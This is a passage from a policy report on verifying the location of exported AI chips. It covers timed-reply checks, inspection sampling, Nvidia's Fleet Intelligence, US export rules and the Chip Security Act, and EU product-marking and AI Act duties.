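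A tracker follows the shipment, so it does not identify the chips inside. In the Supermicro-linked case, a logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes, so a tracker in the original packaging would have stayed behind. Investigators also have to suspect a shipment before they put a tracker in it. Trackers are therefore better for gathering evidence about a known smuggling route than for checking every chip a company exports.

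In a video inspection, an auditor watches remotely while someone at the site shows the equipment. Avellar considers this less costly than a visit but easier to fake, and warns that a dishonest owner could use AI to generate the video feed.

| Method | What it can show | Works in transit? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed reply | A running chip is within a certain distance of a server | No | The chip must be on and connected |
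| Satellite positioning | A position to within 3–100 metres | Outdoors | Signals are easy to fake and weak indoors |
| Inventory software | Which chips the owner's computers report | No | The owner controls the computers |
| Sworn statement | Who vouched for the location | Yes | Liars can sign too |
| Hidden tracker | Where a shipment went | Yes | Covers few shipments and no individual chips |
| Video inspection | What the camera shows | Rarely | The owner may stage it |
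| On-site inspection | Which chips are present that day | At stops | Cost |

### How many chips an inspector has to check

On-site inspection provides the strongest evidence, but inspectors cannot look at every chip. Semiconductor Engineering describes an older practice in which employees watched a production run, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. This is expensive and relies on the employees' honesty. Sampling is cheaper, and the sample size depends mainly on how large a gap the inspector wants to detect.

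Suppose 1 per cent of the chips on a list are missing, and an inspector picks entries at random and asks to see each chip. The chance that any one chip is present is 0.99, so the chance that all *n* are present is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, the inspector needs

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which gives *n* = 299

If 1 per cent of the chips on a register are missing, about 300 random inspections give a 95 per cent chance of discovering that at least one is missing, however long the register is. The required sample is roughly 3 divided by the missing share, so detecting a gap of 5 per cent takes about 60 checks and detecting a gap of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. Even if all 300 chips are present, the inspector cannot rule out a somewhat smaller gap. On a register of a million chips, a gap just under 1 per cent would be almost 10,000 chips.

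The calculation assumes that an inspector always recognises a missing chip, which is true only if someone reads the identifiers inside the machines. Suppose smugglers have replaced every missing chip with a dummy that has the right sticker, and inspectors who read only stickers notice one dummy in ten. The inspectors then find a problem in 0.1 per cent of their checks instead of 1 per cent, and need about 3,000 checks. If they notice none of the dummies, no number of checks will help. The alleged replicas in the Supermicro-linked case passed an audit in this way.

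Missing chips also tend to come from the same place. If a list covers 100 data centres of equal size and all the missing chips come from one of them, an inspector who checks 30 chips at each of ten centres has only a 10 per cent chance of visiting the right one. A random sample of 300 chips from the whole list would have a 95 per cent chance of including a chip from that centre, but the inspector would have to visit about 95 centres, and the travel would cost far more than reading the identifiers.

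Timed replies can greatly reduce the number of chips an inspector needs to sample. Suppose a million chips are on the list, 10,000 are missing, and landmark servers get fast replies from all but 30,000. If the missing chips are all among those 30,000, they make up a third of that group. Checking eight chips from the group at random then gives a 96 per cent chance of finding a missing one, because (2/3)⁸ is about 0.04. This is a strong argument for using both methods, provided nobody has copied a missing chip's key.

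### The Georgetown study and the price of a system

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the methods in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which came out in September 2026. They judged each by four criteria:

- verifiability, or whether an outsider can confirm the result;
- accuracy, or how precisely it locates the chip;
- security, or how well it resists cheating;
- repeatability, or whether regulators can keep using it.

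Feldgoise told Tavenner that only timed replies and physical inspections currently meet all four criteria. The other methods they reviewed, including satellite positioning, inventory tools, video and mail-in inspections, fall short on security, and some also fall short on verifiability or accuracy.

To compare the two methods that passed, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any scenario. The simulations could not test any cheating method that the researchers did not include, and they do not establish that either method is worth its cost. CSET recommends a system of timed replies, with a small number of physical inspections to investigate leads.

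The researchers propose a trial period in which each company chooses its own method, after which BIS could require the methods that worked best. They would make a single body responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. If responsibility instead passed to each new owner, the last one might be a shell company that no longer exists. They also want a third party certified by BIS to run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

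They describe the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and expect the system to help by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. But they think its shortcomings have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter.

In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that a software-only system of timed replies would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer, also citing the institute, gives a much higher cost of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. At that price, $1 million would pay for only 13 servers over three years.

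The lower figure could be right for a small network around a few smuggling routes, especially if the operator rented existing computers. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, according to Transformer. The higher figure is more plausible for worldwide coverage. Even $12.5 million a year is less than 3 per cent of the $450 million that, according to Avellar, the Trump administration has requested for BIS for 2027.

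The servers may cost less than the staff needed to record where each chip should be, ask owners about chips that don't respond and visit suspicious sites. Avellar reports that BIS is struggling to carry out its existing checks because of its small budget and outdated technology. She suggests that exporters or independent auditors could do some of the work, but there is no system yet for accrediting such auditors.

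### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia told reporters in late 2025 that it was building a software service to monitor the health and inventory of a data centre's GPUs. Customers could choose whether to install it, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. An Nvidia official said it would estimate a chip's location using the security features of recent GPUs and the communication delay to Nvidia's own servers. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* cites a Reuters report that this would indicate which country a processor is in. Nvidia planned to start with its Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

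This description matches Fleet Intelligence, the software that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 it would require neoclouds outside the United States to run. The software had been optional, and a smuggler would never have installed it. Once it is compulsory, a customer whose GPUs do not report will have to explain why.

The software could have helped expose the buyer in the Supermicro-linked case if that buyer had been subject to the requirement. Replicas without working GPUs could not have reported, and the real servers would have sent no report or reported from the wrong place. The software would have made no difference to Hao Global's first order, because Hsu claimed that the end user was in the United States. The requirement also does not cover companies that buy GPUs for their own use, and a front company could claim to be one.

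Nvidia runs the servers that measure the delay, which creates the conflict of interest that the Georgetown researchers wanted to avoid. According to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, the company turned to Asian neoclouds partly because it feared depending on too few customers. It would therefore lose business by reporting one of these neoclouds. US government audits would reduce this problem if the auditors could see each chip's signed replies and timings as well as Nvidia's summary.

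### Back doors, offline sites and rented chips

Some critics worry that a location check would weaken the chip's security. They compare it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal to build a back door into encrypted communications. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that timed replies would "reveal nothing about what's going on inside the chip". The comparison is weak on this point, because the Clipper Chip would have let officials read messages, while a landmark server receives only a signature and a time. But any new code that answers outside messages can contain mistakes. Customers would also have to trust every later update to software they could not refuse to run.

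China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denied this and said its chips have no back doors and no kill switches, which would let someone disable them remotely. Transformer points out that checking location with timed replies requires neither. In its view, Nvidia sees location checks and kill switches or back doors as one problem, because foreign customers who distrust American chips may buy from a competitor such as Huawei.

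Supporters reply that the proposed law would not require such features. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that backs the bill, claims that the act "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware. But the passage it quotes only rules out interpreting the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so a manufacturer could still add one by choice. IAPS also suggested in 2024 that regulators might one day disable or slow down chips whose location they could not verify. Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to worry about what could follow a location check, even if the check itself is harmless.

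It is uncertain how much business Nvidia would lose because of this suspicion. Its sales to Chinese data centres are already close to zero, so it has little to lose there. Sales elsewhere matter more, and location checks could help them as well as harm them. AI Frontiers argues that the checks could make Washington more willing to allow exports to countries on good terms with both the United States and China. IAPS similarly expects the checks to reduce the need for bans on whole countries.

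Industry groups also doubt that the technology is ready. In July 2025 two of them, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, urged Congress to order a technical review before legislating, and called the tracking requirements "burdensome". Redesigning a chip typically takes two or three years, according to Transformer. James Petrie, a chip-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, replies that recent chips already contain the necessary key and communication hardware, so Nvidia would only need to update the firmware. IAPS estimated that this could take as little as six months. Nvidia's decision to require its own software suggests that the technology is ready for recent chips, but is weaker evidence for older chips or other manufacturers' products.

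Some military and research data centres have no outside connection, so their chips could not send a timed reply. CAIS Action Fund says the bill's periodic on-site audits would cover these sites. This works for an honest laboratory with good reasons to stay offline, but a dishonest owner could also claim to need an offline site and would then face only occasional visits. Regulators could reduce this risk by accepting the exception only for sites they had approved before delivery.

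*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, from Tech Policy Press, argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. The Georgetown study contradicts this, at least for occasional country-level checks. The article's other objection, that location reveals little about who benefits from a chip, is much stronger. A rented GPU could answer the landmark server promptly every day, with a valid signature, whoever was using it. This objection applies to the chips that Megaspeed leased to Chinese companies, and ChinaTalk estimates that two-fifths of China's AI computing power comes through the cloud.

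## What does United States law demand of exported AI chips?

US export law closely regulates the sale of AI chips but barely regulates where they go afterwards. Before shipping, an exporter must establish what kind of chip it is selling, who will use it and, since November 2026, whether the buyer will rent out its computing power to Chinese companies. No general rule yet requires anyone to check later that the chip is still where it was sent. The Chip Security Act would add that requirement, and as of 4 December 2026 it was close to passing but not yet law.

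### What an exporter must do now

An exporter first checks whether its product falls under 3A090 or 4A090, the classification numbers for advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them. If it does, the exporter needs a licence to send it to Macau or any country in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. The group includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

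The location of the buyer's parent company matters as much as the buyer's own address. An exporter needs a licence to sell to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, just as it would to sell in Beijing. This requirement became unclear after the government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 worldwide licensing scheme that it never enforced. BIS confirmed the requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

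Since 19 November exporters have also needed a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters also need a licence for the United Arab Emirates, unless the transaction involves only preapproved companies. The servers in the Earthmade case, which a packing list allegedly showed going to Kuala Lumpur, would need a licence today.

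BIS decides applications for the five countries case by case, and it will weigh how well each country enforces its own export controls. This now gives their governments a reason to collect better records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA.

A buyer with American headquarters, or an American parent company, doesn't need a licence in these five countries. The exporter sends BIS a monthly report of such sales instead.

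Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed sales of the H200 and similar chips to China itself case by case. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), applicants must affirm that the chips are not for military, nuclear or other weapons uses, and that no military user or company on certain restricted lists will get remote access to them. The Chinese buyer must also have procedures for screening its own customers (BIS, 2026). These conditions depend largely on the buyer's honesty. They also matter less now that Nvidia has, according to Eastland, stopped selling H200s under these licences.

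Exporters can't avoid these duties by not asking questions. Under the export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. If a data centre operator refuses to identify its customers, the exporter therefore has to resolve that warning sign before shipping.

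### When the buyer rents out its chips

The November rule also covers chips that someone in China uses remotely. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI because an executive order replaced the older term.

Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million in total processing performance. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. Access through an intermediary counts, as does capacity spread over "linked" data centres, which share computing resources or workloads.

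Suppose an operator rents 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Singapore to a Chinese company. Each group scores 400 × 15,824 = 6,329,600, about half the threshold. If the two sites share workloads, they count together and score 12,659,200, so the operator needs a licence. The GPUs in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system score 140,000 each, so 86 of them, little more than one 72-GPU system, would be enough to require a licence.

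The duty continues after delivery. An operator that later starts renting this much capacity to such a company must get its own licence, and the original supplier must tell it so at the time of sale. Operators already doing so when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. According to Jones Day, the rule also applies when someone uses remote access to train models for these companies, so they cannot avoid it by hiring a foreign contractor to do the training. The exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, and an operator relying on it must file a notice with BIS.

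This is the first US rule that clearly covers the kind of leasing Megaspeed did. A data centre in Singapore could pass every location check and still break the rule. But BIS will learn about a violation only if the operator's customer records are accurate, and a Chinese company can rent chips through a shell company as easily as it can buy them through one.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. An operator could cite both facts when contesting a penalty. Congress may settle the matter through the AI Overwatch Act, which is in the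 same defence package as the Chip Security Act and has its own provisions on remote access by Chinese AI firms. BIS could also revise the rule after public comments close on 19 January 2027.

The rule also covers foundries and packagers, which already had to presume that an advanced logic chip was an upper-tier AI chip. Until November they could overcome that presumption with a packager's statement about the chip, whoever had designed it. Now the designer itself generally needs approval or authorisation from BIS if it or its ultimate parent is in China, in certain other restricted groups or in one of the five newly controlled countries. The change is aimed at the weakness exposed by the Huawei dies, when TSMC knew what it was making but not for whom. It also affects companies under no suspicion. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised and face immediate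 disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

### Do exporters have to track serial numbers?

No rule now in force appears to require exporters to identify individual chips. The most detailed reporting duty is monthly and covers sales to American-owned buyers in the five countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what each report must contain: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the classification, the product name and stock code, the processing performance, the quantity and the date. Every unit of a product shares the same stock code, so none of these entries identifies an individual chip.

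Suppose an exporter reports shipping 1,000 GPUs to a data centre in Malaysia, and the operator then sells 100 and replaces them with 100 of the same model bought elsewhere. An inspector who counts the GPUs and checks their model will find that they match the report. To discover the swap, the inspector would need the exporter's list of serial numbers. Exporters often keep such a list for warranty purposes, but the reporting rule does not require them to submit it.

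### The Chip Security Act, from location to diversion

The act has become more flexible, and in some ways weaker, with each version. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), in May 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft, also titled *Chip Security Act* (2025), followed in July. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a longer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the annual defence bill in June 2026.

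| Clause | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Fit chips with location verification before export | Secure chips with mechanisms that verify location | Secure chips with a mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted them to a country of concern |
| Accepted methods | Not listed | Audits, company certifications, timed replies, others that verify location | Audits, company statements, timed replies, others that show no diversion |
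| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Compulsory for licence holders | Compulsory for licence holders | Commerce may require them |
| Record of each chip's location and end user | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one, with data from more companies |
| Kill switches | No limit | Act does not direct Commerce to require them | Same |
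| Waiver | None | After a wider export rule has failed | If the burden on competitiveness and security is too great |

The most important change is to the main duty. In the May 2025 bill, it concerned where a chip is. In the June 2026 amendment, it concerns whether the chip has entered a prohibited country, meaning one under a US arms embargo or any other that the Commerce Secretary names. If someone moves a chip from Malaysia to Brazil without permission, the mechanism does not have to detect it, because Brazil is not under an embargo. This makes compliance much easier, because a landmark server only has to show that a chip is outside China.

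The narrower duty also leaves out chips that go to the wrong user. The May 2025 bill would have required a licence holder to report credible information that a chip had gone to a different user, even if the chip had never left the country. The June amendment's mechanism and optional reports cover only diversion to a country of concern. Giving a chip to an unapproved user can still break other export rules, but the amended act would not help detect it.

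The methods also vary widely in strength. One is periodic on-site audits or inventories. Another is a periodic statement from a company with American headquarters, or another company Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips. The amendment calls this an "attestation", meaning the company's word rather than cryptographic attestation. The American company must keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal, so this option would suit a large US cloud company with data centres abroad. The amendment also accepts timed replies to a landmark server and any other method that gives Commerce "significant confidence" that no diversion has occurred.

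Commerce may choose different methods for different regions and companies, which is sensible because a data centre near the Chinese border poses a greater risk than one in Norway. But the amendment does not require auditors to read the chips' electronic identifiers, and dummy servers allegedly passed the audit in the Supermicro-linked case. The act's effect will depend heavily on what Commerce requires of an audit.

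### The timetable

If the president signed the June text on 20 December 2026, the Commerce Department would begin an assessment at once and report to Congress by 18 July 2027 on which mechanisms it planned to require. It would publish draft regulations by 16 September and the final rule by 20 December 2027. The May 2025 bill, signed on the same day, would have required location verification by 18 June 2027.

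The 95 days between draft and final rule are short for a technical regulation that needs public comments, so Commerce could easily miss the last deadline. Rehman worries instead that a year is too long, and notes that Commerce could act before the deadlines. The wording also gives Commerce some discretion. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas the June amendment requires them to the extent consistent with Commerce's own report, so the duty would be small if the report recommended little.

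Commerce would then assess possible improvements within two years of enactment and every year for three years after that. It could require the improvements, but the June text does not oblige it to.

The duty also leaves a gap for chips already abroad, because it applies only to a chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. A GPU that has been in a Thai data centre since 2024 would therefore seem to need no mechanism until its owner sells or moves it, and a smuggler would be unlikely to ask for one then.

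### Records and failed checks

Under all three versions, Commerce "may" keep a record of every covered chip with its location and current end user. This record would be close to the national register that Cheng proposed, although it would cover only chips abroad. Because keeping it is optional, Commerce could meet every deadline in the act without starting it.

The June amendment widens the list of people who would have to supply the information. Earlier versions covered only holders of export licences, but the June version covers anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution or export. That could include warehouses and resellers, where other records tend to have gaps.

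In 2025 the duty to report was compulsory, and it applied when a licence holder had credible information of diversion or tampering. The June amendment lets Commerce decide whether to require reports at all. If it does, a company would have to report when a mechanism could not confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip had not gone to a country of concern. This trigger is better in one respect, because a company would have to report a chip that went silent without waiting for evidence of smuggling. But many silent chips are only spares or under repair, so the length of the "reasonable time" would determine whether BIS received useful leads or thousands of false alarms.

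A violation of the act would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which punishes the most serious wilful offences with up to 20 years in prison.

### What the act would not require

The June amendment also lists things that it does not direct Commerce to do:

- require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's function, such as kill switches or geofencing, or that meaningfully weaken its cybersecurity;
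- require location verification that needs physical changes to hardware;
- apply the mechanism requirements to a foundry, unless it also designs the chip;
- cover products that nobody designed or marketed for AI data centres;
- apply anything to chips inside the United States.

Geofencing here means a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The clause limits what the act requires but leaves Commerce's other powers unchanged. It is still a clear retreat from the May 2025 bill, which would have required Commerce to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. The June amendment omits that study, and the July draft appears to strike it out.

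The hardware clause in the July draft ruled out any requirement for a "hardware-based" location check, which could have excluded checks that rely on the secret key in a chip's silicon. The June wording that replaced it excludes only requirements that need new hardware, so Commerce could ask Nvidia to use the keys already in its recent GPUs through a firmware update. Chips without such a key would need audits or company statements.

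Foundries would not have to install anything, but the June list of people who must supply information includes those involved in manufacture. Commerce could therefore try to get TSMC's list of chip identities for its record, though TSMC might not give it to a foreign government.

The exemption for chips inside the United States could let smugglers buy chips without the mechanism and then export them. Hao Global's first order from Lenovo, supposedly for an American end user, would have needed no mechanism, and smugglers who mislabel goods to get them through customs are unlikely to add one. This loophole matters less if Nvidia puts the same firmware on every chip it sells, which would probably be simpler than making two versions.

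### Where the bill stands

By mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Leaders of the two chambers then negotiated a single text. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed was Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Banking Committee, who gave it on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), relaying Politico, describes this as his first sign of support for the chip measures.

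As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not published the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. Eastland's sources expected publication within days and said that the chip bills had undergone "minimal changes", but did not say which version had been changed. The June amendment is therefore a good guide to the act's structure but not to its exact wording.

The act is likely to pass. Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than half a century, and the chip measures have survived the stage at which the White House usually lobbies for changes. A year earlier, Nvidia led a successful campaign to remove another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill. Since then, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has briefly resigned over a scandal linked to a Singapore company under export investigation, and Nvidia has lost support in Washington.

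### Would tracking cost American companies their customers?

Industry opponents have mainly argued that tracking might not work and that it would drive buyers to foreign competitors. Nvidia has weakened the first argument by deciding to require its own tracking software. The June amendment partly grants the technical review that the Semiconductor Industry Association asked for, since Commerce must first assess cost and feasibility, but Congress would already have imposed the requirement by then.

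The argument about competitors has a precedent. In 1998 Congress used the annual defence bill to place commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, after concerns that American satellite makers had helped China to improve its rockets. European manufacturers went on to sell satellites without controlled American parts, and the American share of the world market shrank. The export rules probably explain only part of the decline, because other things also hurt American satellite makers in those years, including the collapse of the telecommunications boom. Congress allowed the rules to be loosened in the defence bill for 2013.

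Two differences weaken the comparison with the satellite rules. Those rules required a slow, weapons-style licence even for sales to allies, whereas the Chip Security Act would add a check to sales that the US government already permits. Satellite buyers could also turn to European suppliers of similar quality. AI chip buyers outside China have fewer alternatives that match Nvidia's best products, though this could change as Huawei improves.

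The drafters included a waiver to address this risk. Commerce would assess foreign chips every year and could suspend any of the requirements if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would also have to find that its existing export powers could not deal with the volume of foreign chips on the market, and give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. Because this test is demanding, an administration that wanted to help Nvidia would probably find it easier to choose lenient mechanisms than to use the waiver.

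Supporters reply that tracking could increase exports. The May 2025 bill states that better detection could allow "increased flexibility in export controls", and the June amendment directs Commerce to recommend looser controls for chips with security mechanisms. Looser controls have mattered more since November, when Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries came under a licence requirement because of diversion. A seller that could prove its chips had stayed in Malaysia would have a strong case for easier licences there. But the amendment requires only recommendations, so buyers would bear the cost of tracking with no guarantee of looser controls.

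Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-led the House bill, is a physicist who designed chips before he entered politics. He has argued that the technical tools to keep AI chips out of the wrong hands already exist. Nvidia's software supports his claim for its recent GPUs, at least where the customer cooperates.

### Rewards for informants

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed in 2025 and the Senate has passed, relies on informants rather than the signals and audits that the Chip Security Act relies on. It would set up a whistleblower programme at BIS, with a confidential channel for tips and protection against retaliation by employers. Informants could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that the government collects in large cases. The Act is not one of the three chip measures that leaders agreed to attach to the defence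 bill.

The smuggling cases are good evidence for this approach. Informants helped to expose both Operation Gatekeeper and Tommy Shad English's orders. Repacking a few thousand servers takes drivers, warehouse workers and clerks, and any of them could report it. Rewards also work where location checks do not, such as in transit or when a customer is only a front. But BIS has to investigate the tips, and a large reward attracts many poor ones. The programme would also do little against a scheme run entirely by people in China, who would risk a great deal by contacting the US government.

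### A licence for each chip to run

Foster has proposed going further than location checks. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to make regulators write rules on tracking chips and on preventing them from starting up without a proper licence. Unlike an export licence, which permits a sale once, an operating licence would have to stay valid for as long as the chip was in use.

In a scheme researchers have described, an authority would sign a small digital file naming one chip and an expiry date. The chip would check the signature and the date when it started, and without a valid file it would not run, or would run slowly. The owner would need to renew the file before it expired, and the authority could refuse if it had reason to think the chip had moved.

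Under the Chip Security Act, a diverted GPU that never responds to a landmark server keeps working. With 90-day licences, the same GPU would stop working within three months, even if nobody had noticed it was missing. Offline data centres could use the system too, because an operator could carry the licence file in by hand.

The objections are just as serious. A mistake or cyberattack at the licensing authority could shut down thousands of lawful data centres, and anyone who stole its signing key could license every smuggled chip. A million chips on 90-day licences would need about four million renewals a year, so software would have to approve nearly all of them and might approve a front company whose paperwork was in order.

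Foreign governments would object most, because Washington could shut down their computers by letting an operating licence lapse. The Chip Security Act's supporters have assured buyers that it requires no kill switch, and the June amendment does not direct Commerce to require one. Foster's plan would need a separate law, and passing one would make those assurances much harder to believe.

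## What marks and certificates does product law require of AI machines?

Product law governs whether a machine is safe enough to sell, unlike export law, which governs where a chip may go. The marks that product law requires usually identify a model and the company responsible for it, and only a few identify an individual machine. In the European Union, for example, it is generally illegal to sell a robot without a CE mark, but a robot without a serial number may be legal.

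### How a product gets its CE mark

EU laws that require a CE mark draw on a common template, the European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008). The decision does not bind companies directly. Lawmakers copy its standard clauses into the law for each kind of product, and they may depart from them where an industry needs something different. Under those clauses, a maker has to:

1. design the product to meet the safety requirements for its type;
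2. write technical documentation, with drawings, test reports and an analysis of the risks;
3. carry out a conformity assessment, which shows whether the product meets the requirements;
4. draw up a declaration of conformity, by which it takes responsibility for the product;
5. affix the CE mark visibly, legibly and indelibly;
6. put its name and address on the product, with a type, batch or serial number.

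How much outside checking a product gets depends on the assessment procedure. Under the lightest one, module A, the maker assesses the product itself and declares on its "sole responsibility" that it complies. Under module B, a notified body examines the design and often a specimen. Notified bodies are independent organisations approved by a national government. Lawmakers choose which procedures to allow for each product according to its risks. A CE mark on its own therefore shows that the maker has accepted responsibility, but often nobody else has tested the product.

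The clause that requires makers to number their products accepts a type, batch or serial number "or other element", so a maker can print the same type number on every unit. This suits a system for checking designs, because every unit of a bad design has the same fault. It is less helpful when only some units are faulty, or when an inspector needs to match a particular robot to an invoice.

### What changes for robots in January 2027

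The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), the EU intends it to address new risks from AI and from autonomous mobile machines such as robots. Machines that go on the EU market before that date must meet the old directive, and dealers may keep selling them afterwards.

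The regulation defines machinery, roughly, as a set of parts linked for a specific application, with a drive system and at least one moving part. It also covers a machine that lacks only the software for its intended application, so a maker can't escape the rules by selling a humanoid robot without the program for its job.

AI servers fall outside the regulation because it excludes information technology equipment already covered by other EU laws on electrical or radio equipment. The same exclusion applies to household appliances for domestic use, such as robot vacuum cleaners, which need a CE mark under those other laws. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a humanoid robot for housework. The regulation also excludes machines specially designed for military or police purposes, and research machines for temporary use in laboratories. An unmarked prototype in a university may therefore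 be lawful. One at a trade fair may also be lawful if a visible sign states that it does not comply and is not for sale.

Every other robot must show its model, series or type, the year its maker finished it, any batch or serial number "that exists", and the maker's name and contact details. The batch or serial number clause does not require makers to number their robots. If the machine is too small for any of these details, they can go on the packaging or in an accompanying document.

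Most robots will need no outside assessment. The exceptions depend on what the AI does:

| Machine | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| In none of the regulation's listed categories | The maker |
| Listed in the lower-risk part, such as a protective device that detects people | The maker, if it follows official standards covering all the requirements; otherwise a notified body takes part |
| Has a safety function that relies on "self-evolving" machine learning | A notified body takes part, but only for that safety system |

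If a delivery robot uses machine learning to plan its route but an ordinary laser scanner to stop before it hits someone, its maker can probably assess it without a notified body (an independent assessor). If a learned vision system decides when to stop, the maker may need one. However, the regulation does not define "self-evolving". A model that keeps learning after the sale clearly qualifies, but a maker that trains a model once and then freezes it could argue that the model does not evolve. That reading would exempt many robots from outside checks.

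When a notified body has taken part, its identification number must follow the CE mark. If a robot's safety depends on self-evolving AI and its CE mark has no number after it, an inspector can tell from the plate alone that either the maker skipped the required assessment or the plate is wrong.

An importer must check that the maker has done the assessment and the paperwork and that the markings are in place. It must also add its own name and address. A distributor must check the CE mark, the declaration, the instructions and the identifying information before selling. Either one legally becomes the manufacturer if it sells the robot under its own brand.

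A person who substantially modifies a robot also takes on the manufacturer's duties. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates or increases a danger that requires new protective measures. Modifications can be digital, so a company that loads new control software onto a robot may become its legal manufacturer even though the plate still names the original one. People who modify their own robots for private use are exempt.

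For ten years, each company in the supply chain must be able to tell the authorities who supplied it and which companies it supplied. This lets investigators trace a machine from the factory to the last dealer. They may not be able to trace it further, because the duty covers makers, importers, distributors and their representatives, but not a hotel or hospital that uses a robot.

### What the AI Act adds

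The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and models, but not chips or servers as such. Its strictest duties for systems apply to those it classifies as high-risk, which fall into two groups. The first covers systems with listed uses in areas such as biometrics, employment, education and migration. The second covers AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, where the product needs an independent assessment.

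Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must assess it, draw up a declaration of conformity and affix a CE mark, which can be digital if the system is supplied only digitally. Importers and distributors must check the mark and the declaration. Importers must also check the technical documentation, and distributors the instructions. Neither may supply a system they have reason to believe does not comply.

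The Act also creates a public EU database of high-risk systems. Before selling a system with one of the listed uses, the provider must register itself and the system. The entry includes the system's name, purpose and status, and the countries where it is available. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead, and entries on policing and migration go into a section closed to the public.

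This database cannot substitute for a chip register because each entry describes an AI system rather than an individual machine. A thousand computers running the same recruitment software share one entry, which contains no serial numbers. High-risk AI built into a product as a safety component needs no entry unless it also has one of the listed uses.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

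| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed by use, such as recruitment or biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

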